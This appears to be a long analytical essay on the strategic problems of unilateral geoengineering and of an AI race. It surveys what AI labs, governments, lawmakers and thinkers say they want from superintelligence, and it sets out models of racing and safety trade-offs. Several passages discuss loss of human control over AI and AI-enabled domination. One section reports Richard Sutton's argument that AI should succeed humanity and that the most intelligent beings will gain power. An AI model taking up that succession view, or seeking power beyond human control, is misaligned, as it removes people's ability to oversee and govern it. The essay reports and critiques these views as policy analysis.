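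If too much cooling is as harmful as too little, λ is one half and a simple majority is enough. In the six-team game, a simple majority would produce the best total, 6. Weitzman thought too much cooling was more dangerous and suggested a λ of three-quarters, so that a quarter of the votes could reduce the cooling. Under this rule, the six teams would stop at 2 because only four of them would vote to go higher.

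Weitzman admitted that his proposal was almost surely naive, since countries have rarely agreed to be bound by international votes. His proof also assumes that everyone suffers equally when the outcome is a given distance from their ideal. The free driver has the least reason of any country to accept the vote, because it can get the temperature it wants without one.

### Paying the free driver to stop

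Compensation was the most promising solution to the rival-futures game, and in theory it also works here. Suppose one team wants a total of 2 and the other wants 10. If the second team sets the total at 10, it earns 110 points and the first earns 70. If it stops at 2, it earns 62 and the first earns 150. Both would be better off if the first team paid the second between 48 and 80 points to stop at 2.

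A larger group makes this harder. With six teams, persuading the two keenest to stop at 6 takes at least 64 points, or 32 for each. The other four teams gain 40 each if that happens, so any one of them would lose by providing all 64 points alone. At least two must contribute, and each would prefer to leave it to the others, so trying to stop a free driver this way creates a free-rider problem.

In *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues (2023) let six teams propose any payment to any other team, and the average total fell only from 9.8 to 9.5. It fell to 8.2 in a simpler version, where the four less keen teams chose from a short list of offers, which the two keenest could accept only jointly, sharing the money. Group earnings rose by 3 percentage points with unrestricted offers and by 8 with the short list.

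The teams made plenty of offers, but many were too low. When pairs of teams could offer anything they liked, only 28 per cent of the offers to the keener team would have left it at least as well off as free driving, and it accepted only 58 per cent of those. With the short list, 79 per cent of offers were adequate, and the keener teams accepted 82 per cent of those. Limiting the choice of offers helped, and may also help in real negotiations.

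In some ways these teams had an easier task than governments would. They knew exactly what everyone wanted, whereas a real government could exaggerate how much cooling it wanted in order to be paid more. The software also paid automatically when a team did what it had agreed to do. But the teams could not discuss an offer before making it, as governments can.

### Would one country really act alone?

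The estimate of $8 billion a year covers the particles and the means of getting them into the stratosphere, but not what other countries might do in response. Weitzman said a country could act alone "if unopposed", and opponents could impose trade sanctions or even attack the aircraft. In the six-team game, the two keenest teams gain 32 points each by going from 6 to 10, so a penalty of more than 32 points each would be enough to stop them. The other teams lose 40 points each from the extra cooling, so they might give up some points to impose that penalty.

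A country would have to keep spraying for as long as it wanted the cooling, which would give opponents years to put pressure on it. But stopping suddenly would cause a warming shock, a risk that the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, notes in its *Climate interventions Programme factsheet*. Once a programme had been masking a lot of warming, its opponents might therefore prefer to let it continue, so pressure would work best before spraying began or soon afterwards.

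These obstacles reduce the number of plausible free drivers but do not remove the problem. A poor country facing severe heat probably could not withstand sanctions from several great powers, but a great power might be able to ignore them. The great power that wanted the most cooling would then determine the temperature.

### Can the ability to retaliate help?

Counteraction was disastrous in the laboratory, where the teams could not sign a treaty to avoid it. *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering* (Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, 2018) models two countries that can sign one. They can agree to cool the planet together by the amount that is best for both combined, or agree to a moratorium, in which neither intervenes.

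The outcome depends on how far apart the two countries' preferences are. If both want similar amounts of cooling, neither counteracts the other, and each tries to leave the expense to the other. Free driving begins only when their preferences differ more. To illustrate with the paper's equations and made-up numbers, suppose Country A wants the planet to be 2.25°C cooler and Country B wants it 0.25°C warmer. Each country's loss is 4 times the square of the gap between the actual temperature and its ideal, plus 2 times the square of its own intervention, with both measured in degrees.

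| Outcome | A's loss | B's loss | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cools alone | 6.75 | 12.25 | 19.00 |
| Both intervene against each other | 25.23 | 13.23 | 38.46 |
| They cool together | 7.81 | 5.58 | 13.39 |
| Moratorium | 20.25 | 0.25 | 20.50 |

If B cannot counteract A's cooling, A prefers to cool alone and will not sign a treaty. If B can, A must choose between a clash, in which it loses 25.23, and a treaty. Both actors would accept either treaty to avoid the clash, but A wants to cool together and B wants a moratorium. The threat of retaliation thus turns free driving into a game like Battle of the Sexes.

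Whether counteraction improves on free driving depends on what the two countries choose. A moratorium would leave them slightly worse off in total than free driving did, and they might fail to reach any agreement and clash. Heyen and colleagues found that counteraction could lead to any of these results, depending mainly on how much the countries disagreed. Their model assumes that countries keep their promises and know what the other wants. The laboratory results are the better guide if either assumption fails.

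The threat of geoengineering could also lead countries to cut emissions more. In the model in *International Climate Agreements under the Threat of Solar Geoengineering* (McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues, 2024), countries want less geoengineering when the world has cut emissions more, so those that fear a free driver can restrain it by cutting their own emissions. Many people fear the opposite effect, that governments will cut less if they expect a cheap way to cool the planet later.

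Suppose the country keenest on cooling wants half a unit of it for every unit by which global emissions cuts fall short of the ideal. If the shortfall is 40, it will spray 20 units. If the other countries cut another 10, it will spray only 15. This gives them an "anti-driver" incentive to cut emissions, which is stronger the more damage the extra cooling would do. The threat of spraying can therefore raise or lower emissions cuts. McEvoy and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory experiment in which it raised them on average. In their own model, however, the benefits were small even where the incentive helped more countries join a treaty.

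### The politics of geoengineering in 2026

No country has deployed solar geoengineering on a large scale, and governments have agreed on few rules for it. In 2010, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted what amounts to a moratorium, with an exception for small research projects. The European Parliament's research service notes that no comprehensive international framework covers the technology and that it is unclear which organisation should write one (EPRS, 2026).

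In 2024, Switzerland asked the United Nations Environment Assembly to set up an expert group on solar geoengineering. The African Group, Colombia, Mexico and others opposed the idea, and Switzerland did not try again at the next meeting in December 2025. Governments in Africa and the Pacific want an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering at all.

The European Union moved partly in that direction on 21 April 2026. In the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on EU energy and climate diplomacy* (2026), ministers called for a moratorium on deployment and warned of climate, environmental, security and geopolitical risks. They said the Union would keep discussing possible international rules, including rules for research, but took no position on whether there should be more research.

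People who agree that nobody should deploy solar geoengineering now disagree about whether to research it. Some opponents want to stop any research that could lead to deployment, arguing that nobody could fully test the effects without using it on a large scale for a long time. Supporters of research reply that governments need independent evidence before someone else acts. The British government has no plans to deploy it but is paying for research that includes five small outdoor experiments. According to POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from the British Parliament's science office, funders worldwide spent about $340 million on research between 2007 and 2025, half of it public money.

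This dispute resembles the one over cloning, in which Spain feared that permitting research would make the forbidden use easier. Each side again has a reason to reject the other's compromise, because a research programme could give a future free driver the knowledge it needs, and a ban could leave other countries unable to judge what a free driver was doing.

Stardust, a private company with American and Israeli ties, says it is developing the ability to cool the planet and is looking for government customers, including the United States. CFG's *From moratorium to mandate* describes a start-up raising tens of millions of dollars for patented technology that it plans to sell to governments, and warns that a market is emerging. A country without the necessary aircraft or expertise might then be able to buy them, which would increase the number of possible free drivers. Sellers also have a reason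 to encourage demand, and none of the models described here includes a seller.

Many African and Pacific countries are highly exposed to warming, yet their governments are among those asking for a ban on geoengineering. Researchers often assume in their models that the most exposed countries will be the keenest on it, and Weitzman used Bangladesh and India as examples. The governments asking for a ban may fear the side effects, distrust the countries that would control the technology, or worry that it would weaken efforts to cut emissions. For now, a country's climate is a poor predictor of whether it would become a free driver, though these governments could change their position if the heat became unbearable.

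### When the lesson applies to other technologies

Free driving requires three conditions. The technology must affect people who have not agreed to it and cannot opt out. At least one actor must be able to pay for it and withstand any sanctions or attacks that follow. The actors must also want different amounts of it, so that the amount one prefers is too much for another.

Finally, one actor can impose its preferred outcome only if the others cannot easily undo it. If they can, the likely problem is a clash or constant instability. Otherwise, the outcome depends on whichever actor wants the most among those able to act.

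Reproductive cloning doesn't meet all these conditions because each country can ban it at home without being affected by what others allow. Fossil fuels don't either, because no country can cheaply set the world's temperature by burning them. Advanced AI would meet all the conditions if one developer could get far enough ahead to impose its preferred future on everyone else. While several developers are close together, the outcome also depends on how they race.

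## What futures do the powerful actors in AI want?

By late 2026, many of the people with the most influence over AI had publicly described where they want it to lead. Most of them discuss superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Most also say humans should stay in control of it. They disagree about how quickly to build it, whether to build it at all, and who should control it.

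Public statements are an imperfect guide to what someone would do with real power. Companies want customers and favourable laws, politicians want votes, and promising a good future requires no sacrifice. A statement is better evidence when the speaker asks for something that would leave them with less money or influence.

### Abundance through superintelligence

In *The Future is for Everyone* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised every person an AI agent that knows their goals and works for them day and night. He expects this to bring new medicines, new businesses and, over time, more jobs. He argues that because people have never found one objective answer to what makes the best life, each person should direct their own superintelligence. He most wants to avoid a few institutions keeping the technology for themselves.

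Zuckerberg illustrates this with a court case, quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Lays Out Vision For 'Personal Superintelligence'*. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win with a bad case, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. The example works because two equally good lawyers cancel each other out. A person who wants to release a virus faces no such opponent, and designing a virus may be much easier than stopping one. Zuckerberg would address this by regulating the physical production of dangerous materials more tightly. If that failed, wide access to superintelligence would increase the number of people able to impose an outcome on everyone else.

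His vision also suits his company. The technology newsletter Platformer points out that he asks for looser limits on training data and legal protection for distillation (training a model on the output of someone else's model). Both would help Meta catch up with the leading labs.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also want AI to empower people, but they would limit how far it surpasses them. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, they argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one that reliably does what they intend, if it were far beyond their understanding. They would raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve, and let developers pass each threshold only after showing they have adequate safeguards. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender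 control of the future to it. They also say that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, and that this put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

Altman has named two disasters to avoid: people losing control of the future to AI, and one person or company gaining too much power (both reported in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*). In October he told employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that developers need to train AI. Such a firm would be a free driver. Altman and Brockman's essay rejects a race with only one winner.

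Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, hopes for the most specific benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, create abundance and bring about a renaissance of democracy. But he wants developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. To keep China from using that time to overtake the United States and its allies, he supports denying it advanced chips.

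Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and believes careful developers can make it safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says the chance of disaster depends on how people build and govern AI, so he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz also objects that when Anthropic races to superintelligence to set a good example, it leads others to race too.

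Amodei's plan for a slowdown ends with global coordination, but democracies would coordinate first. China may see the plan much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, as a request to accept restraint while its rival keeps the lead.

### Wang's warning against a handover

On 22 November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published the essay "Superintelligence is Arriving". He wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI, and that people should build technology that gives everyone more agency. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as finding it hard to imagine people controlling a system a thousand times smarter than they are in every field, or AI that improves itself without limits.

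Wang also criticised colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe. A day later he wrote that the present path "is not inevitable", and praised Zuckerberg for asking laboratories to use most of their computing power to serve people rather than to speed up AI's self-improvement (ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026)).

His warning is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's promise unless Meta accepts some ceiling on capability. If nobody can control a system a thousand times smarter than a person, giving everyone such a system would not give them more agency. Altman and Brockman propose a ceiling that could rise over time. Wang says the industry must leave its "default path" but gives few details of where it should go instead.

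### American leadership and Chinese development

President Trump wants the United States to lead in AI and opposes "any form of globalist regulation" that might hold the technology back. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, he called superintelligence "almost completely good" but said it has some bad elements and needs watching (VOA). He appears to use the word for AI in general. His administration has ruled out requiring developers to get a licence before releasing a model, but has taken some measures against national security risks, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

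Trump has been much less specific about the world that American leadership in AI should produce than about leadership itself. Leadership is a position relative to other countries, which makes a deal harder because two countries cannot both be ahead. A government that wanted leadership as a means to prosperity or security would have more to trade.

China's government wants rapid adoption of AI at home and a larger say in international rules for it. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets of more than 70 per cent penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for AI to remain under human control and for every country to have an equal right to develop it. It also opposed exclusive groups and technological monopolies that obstruct other countries, an objection that covers American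 chip controls.

The two governments agree on some limits, such as keeping people involved in military decisions. But agreeing on human control leaves open which humans should have it. Chinese rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Amodei regards AI in the hands of authoritarian powers as one of the main outcomes to prevent. Each government could oppose losing control to machines while considering control by the other nearly as bad.

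### Stopping before superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last at least until scientists broadly agreed that development could proceed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

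Bannon and Rice would agree on very little about a good society, but both signed the statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their signatures support the idea that people can reject a danger together without sharing an ideal. The statement could attract both because it left open what should happen after the prohibition. Someone who hopes to build superintelligence safely in ten years can sign alongside someone who hopes nobody ever will. Those two signatories would disagree about whether to build it if scientists announced that they had solved the safety problem.

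US lawmakers Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules, and imprison some violators for up to 20 years. Sanders told reporters that he does not want to build a system that "could act independently of human control" (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor in the House, shared Wang's essay in November and wrote that Congress could not wait until 2027 to act.

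Sanders and Casar would limit AI at a much lower level of capability than OpenAI would. Their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Altman and Brockman of OpenAI ask how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Both proposals would limit superintelligence, but Sanders and Casar's could require the government to destroy a system that OpenAI considered safely within its limit.

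The bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. It also directs the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere, which partly answers Amodei's objection that rivals would carry on, though other countries may not agree.

### Accepting a successor

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, thinks people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and not fear it. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for expecting this: humanity has no single authority or agreed view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

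Sutton begins with the coordination problem, arguing that rivals who cannot agree on what future they want will not be able to hold back a technology that each of them wants. But governments with no common view of how to run the world still phased out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, so disagreement about the future does not rule out all restraint.

Succession could be inevitable without being good. Sutton says people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. He has also compared calls for central control of AI to calls for central control of people, and prefers decentralised cooperation among agents with different goals. People who value intelligence and discovery wherever they occur may share his hope, but those who value human self-government would see the same future as the handover Wang opposes, even if the successors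 were kind.

Part of this dispute depends on whether AIs could have experiences, because a future full of minds that enjoyed their lives would be very different from one full of machines that felt nothing. But people who agreed that AIs were conscious could still disagree about whether AIs should inherit the world.

Pope Leo XIV holds nearly the opposite view. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. In October 2026 he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility (Catholic World News). He wants humans to oversee decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. He also said that people already know many of the right ethical principles and now need institutions, especially international ones, to apply them. Trump would probably consider some of those institutions globalist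 regulation.

### Gradual change through stronger institutions

Some researchers expect AI to transform society but think organisations will determine how fast. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reject two views in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The first is that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, which many company leaders welcome and many of their strongest critics fear. The second is that existing professions and rules are fixed, and technology must adapt to them.

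Kapoor and colleagues accept that clinical trials take years, which a sceptic might raise against the prediction that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases. But they also ask how to make trials faster, perhaps by testing some drugs in computer simulations. They want institutions to reform themselves and society to become more resilient, so that it can withstand attacks and accidents that safety training fails to prevent.

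This leaves decisions with many hospitals, courts, firms and public agencies instead of one laboratory or world authority. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warned that drastic restrictions designed for superintelligence could do harm, partly by concentrating power. Their approach depends on institutions having time to adapt. If AI began to improve itself as quickly as Wang thinks it might, a court or a medical regulator could be reforming itself to deal with conditions that had already changed.

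### The positions compared

Some actors have not named a worst outcome or a preferred speed, and for them the table gives what their other statements imply.

| Actor | Desired end state | Preferred speed | Who holds power | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Everyone directs a personal superintelligence | Fast, but with limited self-improvement | Individuals | A few institutions control AI, or AI controls people |
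| OpenAI | AI empowers people and stays within limits | Fast between safety thresholds | Competing companies with common standards | People lose control, or one company gains it |
| Anthropic | Cured diseases, abundance, stronger democracy | Slower than now, without a pause | Democracies stay ahead | Disaster from careless building, or authoritarian dominance |
| US government | American leadership | Fast | The United States and its companies | Rules that stifle AI |
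| Chinese government | AI throughout the economy, under human control | Fast | States with equal rights to develop AI | A foreign monopoly, or uncontrolled AI |
| Sanders, Casar and Ansari | No superintelligence | Immediate pause, then a permanent ban | Elected government | AI destroys or disempowers humanity |
| 2025 signatories | None agreed | Prohibition until safe and popular | Scientists and the public can say no | Extinction, or loss of freedom and control |
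| Richard Sutton | AI succeeds humanity | No central brake | Many agents, and eventually the most intelligent | Fear leads to central control |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Reformed institutions spread the benefits | As fast as institutions can adapt | Many institutions | An unprepared society, or one that blocks progress |
| Pope Leo XIV | AI serves human dignity | No faster than people can take responsibility | Accountable people and institutions | Machines decide matters of life and freedom |

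Most of these actors want to avoid people losing control of AI, and several also fear one group gaining too much control over it. Preventing these two outcomes can require opposite policies. A world authority strong enough to stop any dangerous project would have enormous power, while spreading AI widely enough to prevent a monopoly would leave more people able to misuse it.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

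Some of these actors make different forecasts, which evidence could correct. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligence. Since he wrote, an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which makes it harder to argue that AI lacks the intellectual ability. Kapoor and colleagues have a narrower doubt, about open-ended research. They accept that AI is improving quickly on tasks with checkable answers, but when they tested AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Repeating such tests with newer models should show whether the gap is closing.

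Evidence could also show whether developers can monitor and control more capable systems, and whether inspectors could detect a country breaking a pause. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. If he means it, his disagreement with Sanders is partly about facts.

People who agree on the facts may still want different things. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the Sanders bill, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, so "we shouldn't be playing such games". Amodei also expects very large benefits and serious dangers, but he keeps building AI. Even if they agreed on the probability of disaster, they could still disagree about how much risk is acceptable and who may accept it on behalf of everyone else.

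Conflicts of interest are harder to see because people usually present them as one of the other two kinds. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei called for a slower race, and common standards could also protect companies that are already ahead. Meta gains from wide access to its rivals' methods. These interests don't prove that anyone's argument is wrong. A useful test is whether a company would accept the same rule even if the rule made it lose its lead.

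Researchers also study how such visions influence policy before anybody knows whether they are accurate. The sociologist Sheila Jasanoff uses the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a shared and publicly performed vision of a desirable future. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), compared texts from three sources. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute put survival first and wanted global controls. The investor Marc Andreessen wanted unlimited growth and treated stagnation and regulation as the enemy. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded to study AI's present harms, wanted technology to serve marginalised communities and wanted those communities to be able to refuse systems they considered harmful.

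Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three groups narrow the choices governments consider, partly by making the future seem fixed. They chose only one text for each group, so the comparison provides little evidence about disagreement within a group. But they also discuss an earlier study in which Bareis and Katzenbach found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable. Governments then invest on that basis and need returns to justify the investment.

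A belief in inevitability also changes the bargaining. If both governments in the rival-futures game think someone will build superintelligence whatever they do, neither can fall back on a world without it. Each then has more reason to build first or to agree on common rules, depending on how much it trusts the other. If enough developers believed Wang's claim that the path is not inevitable, holding back would again be an option.

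### Is delay itself a harm?

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Stories like this support the argument that delaying AI has victims too, even if nobody can name them in advance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made this argument in two very different forms.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated what humanity loses by taking longer to settle other star systems. He assumed that the local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10¹⁰ people, for a total of 10²³. If each person lived for a century, every second of delay would lose tens of trillions of potential lives. Bostrom still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a short delay wastes only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would waste entirely. He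 calculated that, for someone who wants to maximise total happiness, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

He noted that people who care only about those already alive would see more urgency, because the living may die before the benefits arrive. He developed that view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compared building superintelligence to a risky operation for ageing, a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day from all causes.

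Suppose people now alive can expect to live another 40 years on average, and that superintelligence would raise this to 1,400, roughly what they could expect if they always had a healthy young adult's risk of dying. If the chance that it kills everyone is p, they can expect (1 − p) × 1,400 more years if it is built. This is more than 40 whenever p is below about 97 per cent, so on these assumptions even a very dangerous superintelligence is better than none.

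The calculation compares building now with never building, but most proposals are for building later. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent today, a two-year delay would save lives on balance among people now alive as long as it reduced the risk below about 18.8 per cent. Amodei's proposed slowdown could easily meet this condition if he is right about what developers would do with the time. Lowering the risk from 20 to 19 per cent would justify a delay of about 20 months if we count only people alive today, compared with Bostrom's 10 million years if we count everyone who might ever live, and no experiment can settle whose lives should count.

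Bostrom's 2026 models also allow for safety progress, for people valuing nearer years more, and for each extra year mattering less than the one before. In many cases the best plan was to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers could study the actual system. He warned that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for example by letting less careful developers catch up.

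Critics can question several of his assumptions. Superintelligence might not extend life so much, or its owners might not share the treatment. Medicine might also advance without it. If less powerful AI could raise average remaining life to 200 years, the highest acceptable risk would still be about 86 per cent, down from 97. The larger objection is that most people care about their grandchildren and about humanity continuing after they die. A person with 40 years left might therefore refuse even a small risk of extinction, however much accepting it would raise their own life expectancy.

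The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient can refuse an operation, but a company that builds superintelligence makes the choice for eight billion people, including healthy children and people who would rather die of old age than risk everyone's life. A ban has the same problem, since it would bind dying patients who wanted to take the chance.

### What the public wants

Americans mostly want AI to develop more slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64 per cent held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data reports that result and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in each of the five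 surveys it compared.

Of the actors in the table, the Trump administration is furthest from these views about speed. Amodei is closer, and Altman and Brockman have moved in the same direction. Altman said that asking for limits was "not a natural position" for him, because he loves technological acceleration (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). Public pressure, alarming incidents and the companies' own research may each explain part of the change.

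*Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. A slowdown that was popular in the United States might therefore be unpopular in countries where people expect to gain more from AI. However, people who are excited about AI products such as translation apps may still oppose a superintelligence capable of governing.

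The signatories of the 2025 statement made strong public support a condition for lifting their prohibition, but they did not say how to measure it or in which countries. Polls like these cannot yet show whether the condition is met, because their questions are mostly about speed and danger, with very little about the end state. Among the 64 per cent who think AI is moving too fast, one person may want two more years of safety testing and another may want nobody ever to build superintelligence. Both could vote for a slowdown now and then disagree about whether to build superintelligence when it ended.

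## How does caring who wins change the risks of an AI race?

Companies and governments that all fear an AI disaster may still race, because many of them also fear what a rival would do with the technology if nothing went wrong. The second fear can lead them to accept a high risk of the disaster they all want to avoid. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an influential model of this problem.

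### Trading safety for speed

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 therefore doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

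Suppose a team expects its rival to win at a safety level of 0.9. Letting the rival win is worth (1 − e) × 0.9 to the team, while winning at safety level s is worth s.

| Enmity | Team prefers to win if its safety level is above | Risk of disaster it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | Up to 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | Up to 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | Up to 55% |
| 1 | 0 | Almost any |

With an enmity of 0.5, the team would rather win with a 54 per cent risk of disaster than let a rival win with a 10 per cent risk, even though the team considers disaster the worst outcome.

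A team's enmity depends on both what it thinks of its rival and how bad it thinks a disaster would be. Suppose a government values its own success at 10, its rival's at −10 and human extinction at −1,000. Compared with winning, losing the race is 20 points worse and extinction is 1,010 points worse. Its enmity is the ratio of the two, about 0.02, and it would accept a risk of up to 12 per cent instead of 10. Another government might dislike the rival just as much but rate extinction at −10, because its own rule would end either way, which makes its enmity 1. Persuading a government that extinction would be far worse than defeat can therefore reduce enmity as effectively as persuading it to trust its rival.

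### Leads, competitors and secrecy

When teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can be as careful as its lead allows. If it is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it only by dropping below s − Δ. The runner-up won't do this if overtaking is worth less to it than letting the leader win, so the leader can choose s = Δ/e, where e is enmity, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.4. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would raise it to 0.8.

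The next table applies the paper's formulas to teams whose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With that range, luck in capability can matter as much as the difference between taking full precautions and taking none.

| Teams and enmity | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
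| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk in this model, and more teams usually increase it. But more teams can reduce the risk when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. If capabilities range from 0 to 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

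Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take fewer precautions. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can keep teams from trusting each other enough to reach an agreement. The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that someone will build the AI and that every team knows how much risk it is taking. A team that wrongly believed its project was safe could cause a disaster even if it felt no enmity toward its rivals.

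### The case for racing

The strategic argument for racing begins with the fear that a rival could use advanced AI to dominate everyone else permanently. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the argument from four assumptions. The first is that developers can soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent humans at every cognitive task. The second is that whoever controls AGI first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take control of other states. The third is that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and the fourth is that some rival is already racing or soon will be.

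In a widely read 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that China could use superintelligence to make totalitarian rule permanent. He wanted the United States to build a large lead and use part of that lead to work on safety. Supporters of racing also argue that safety researchers learn more from studying the most capable systems and can use those systems as assistants. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

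*Racing to the Precipice* gives Aschenbrenner some support, because a country that is further ahead can take more precautions without falling behind. But the model takes the lead as given. If a country speeds up to widen its lead and its rival does the same, the lead may stay the same while both become less careful.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of why a government might race anyway. In it, the United States believes it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence it builds. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, leading to either loss of control or Chinese domination. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it builds, because building carries a 10 per cent chance of one of them and waiting carries a 20 per cent chance.

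The answer changes if the government considers domination less bad than losing control. If China would also have a 90 per cent chance of keeping control, waiting carries a 2 per cent chance of losing control and an 18 per cent chance of domination. If we ignore the benefits of success, the United States should wait when it considers domination less than about 44 per cent as bad as losing control.

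### What a winner could still lose

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumption that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, and argue that this makes racing dangerous even for the winner. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to be at the winner's mercy would have a reason to attack first. Losing control of a system able to defeat every army would be catastrophic for the country that built it. Whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so an American victory could end American democracy.

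On one view, there are only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rival could be unaware of what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no need to race against it. The project could be secret, but its data centres would be hard to hide. Or the rival could choose not to attack because it thought it might win the race, but then the race would be too close for anyone to slow down for safety.

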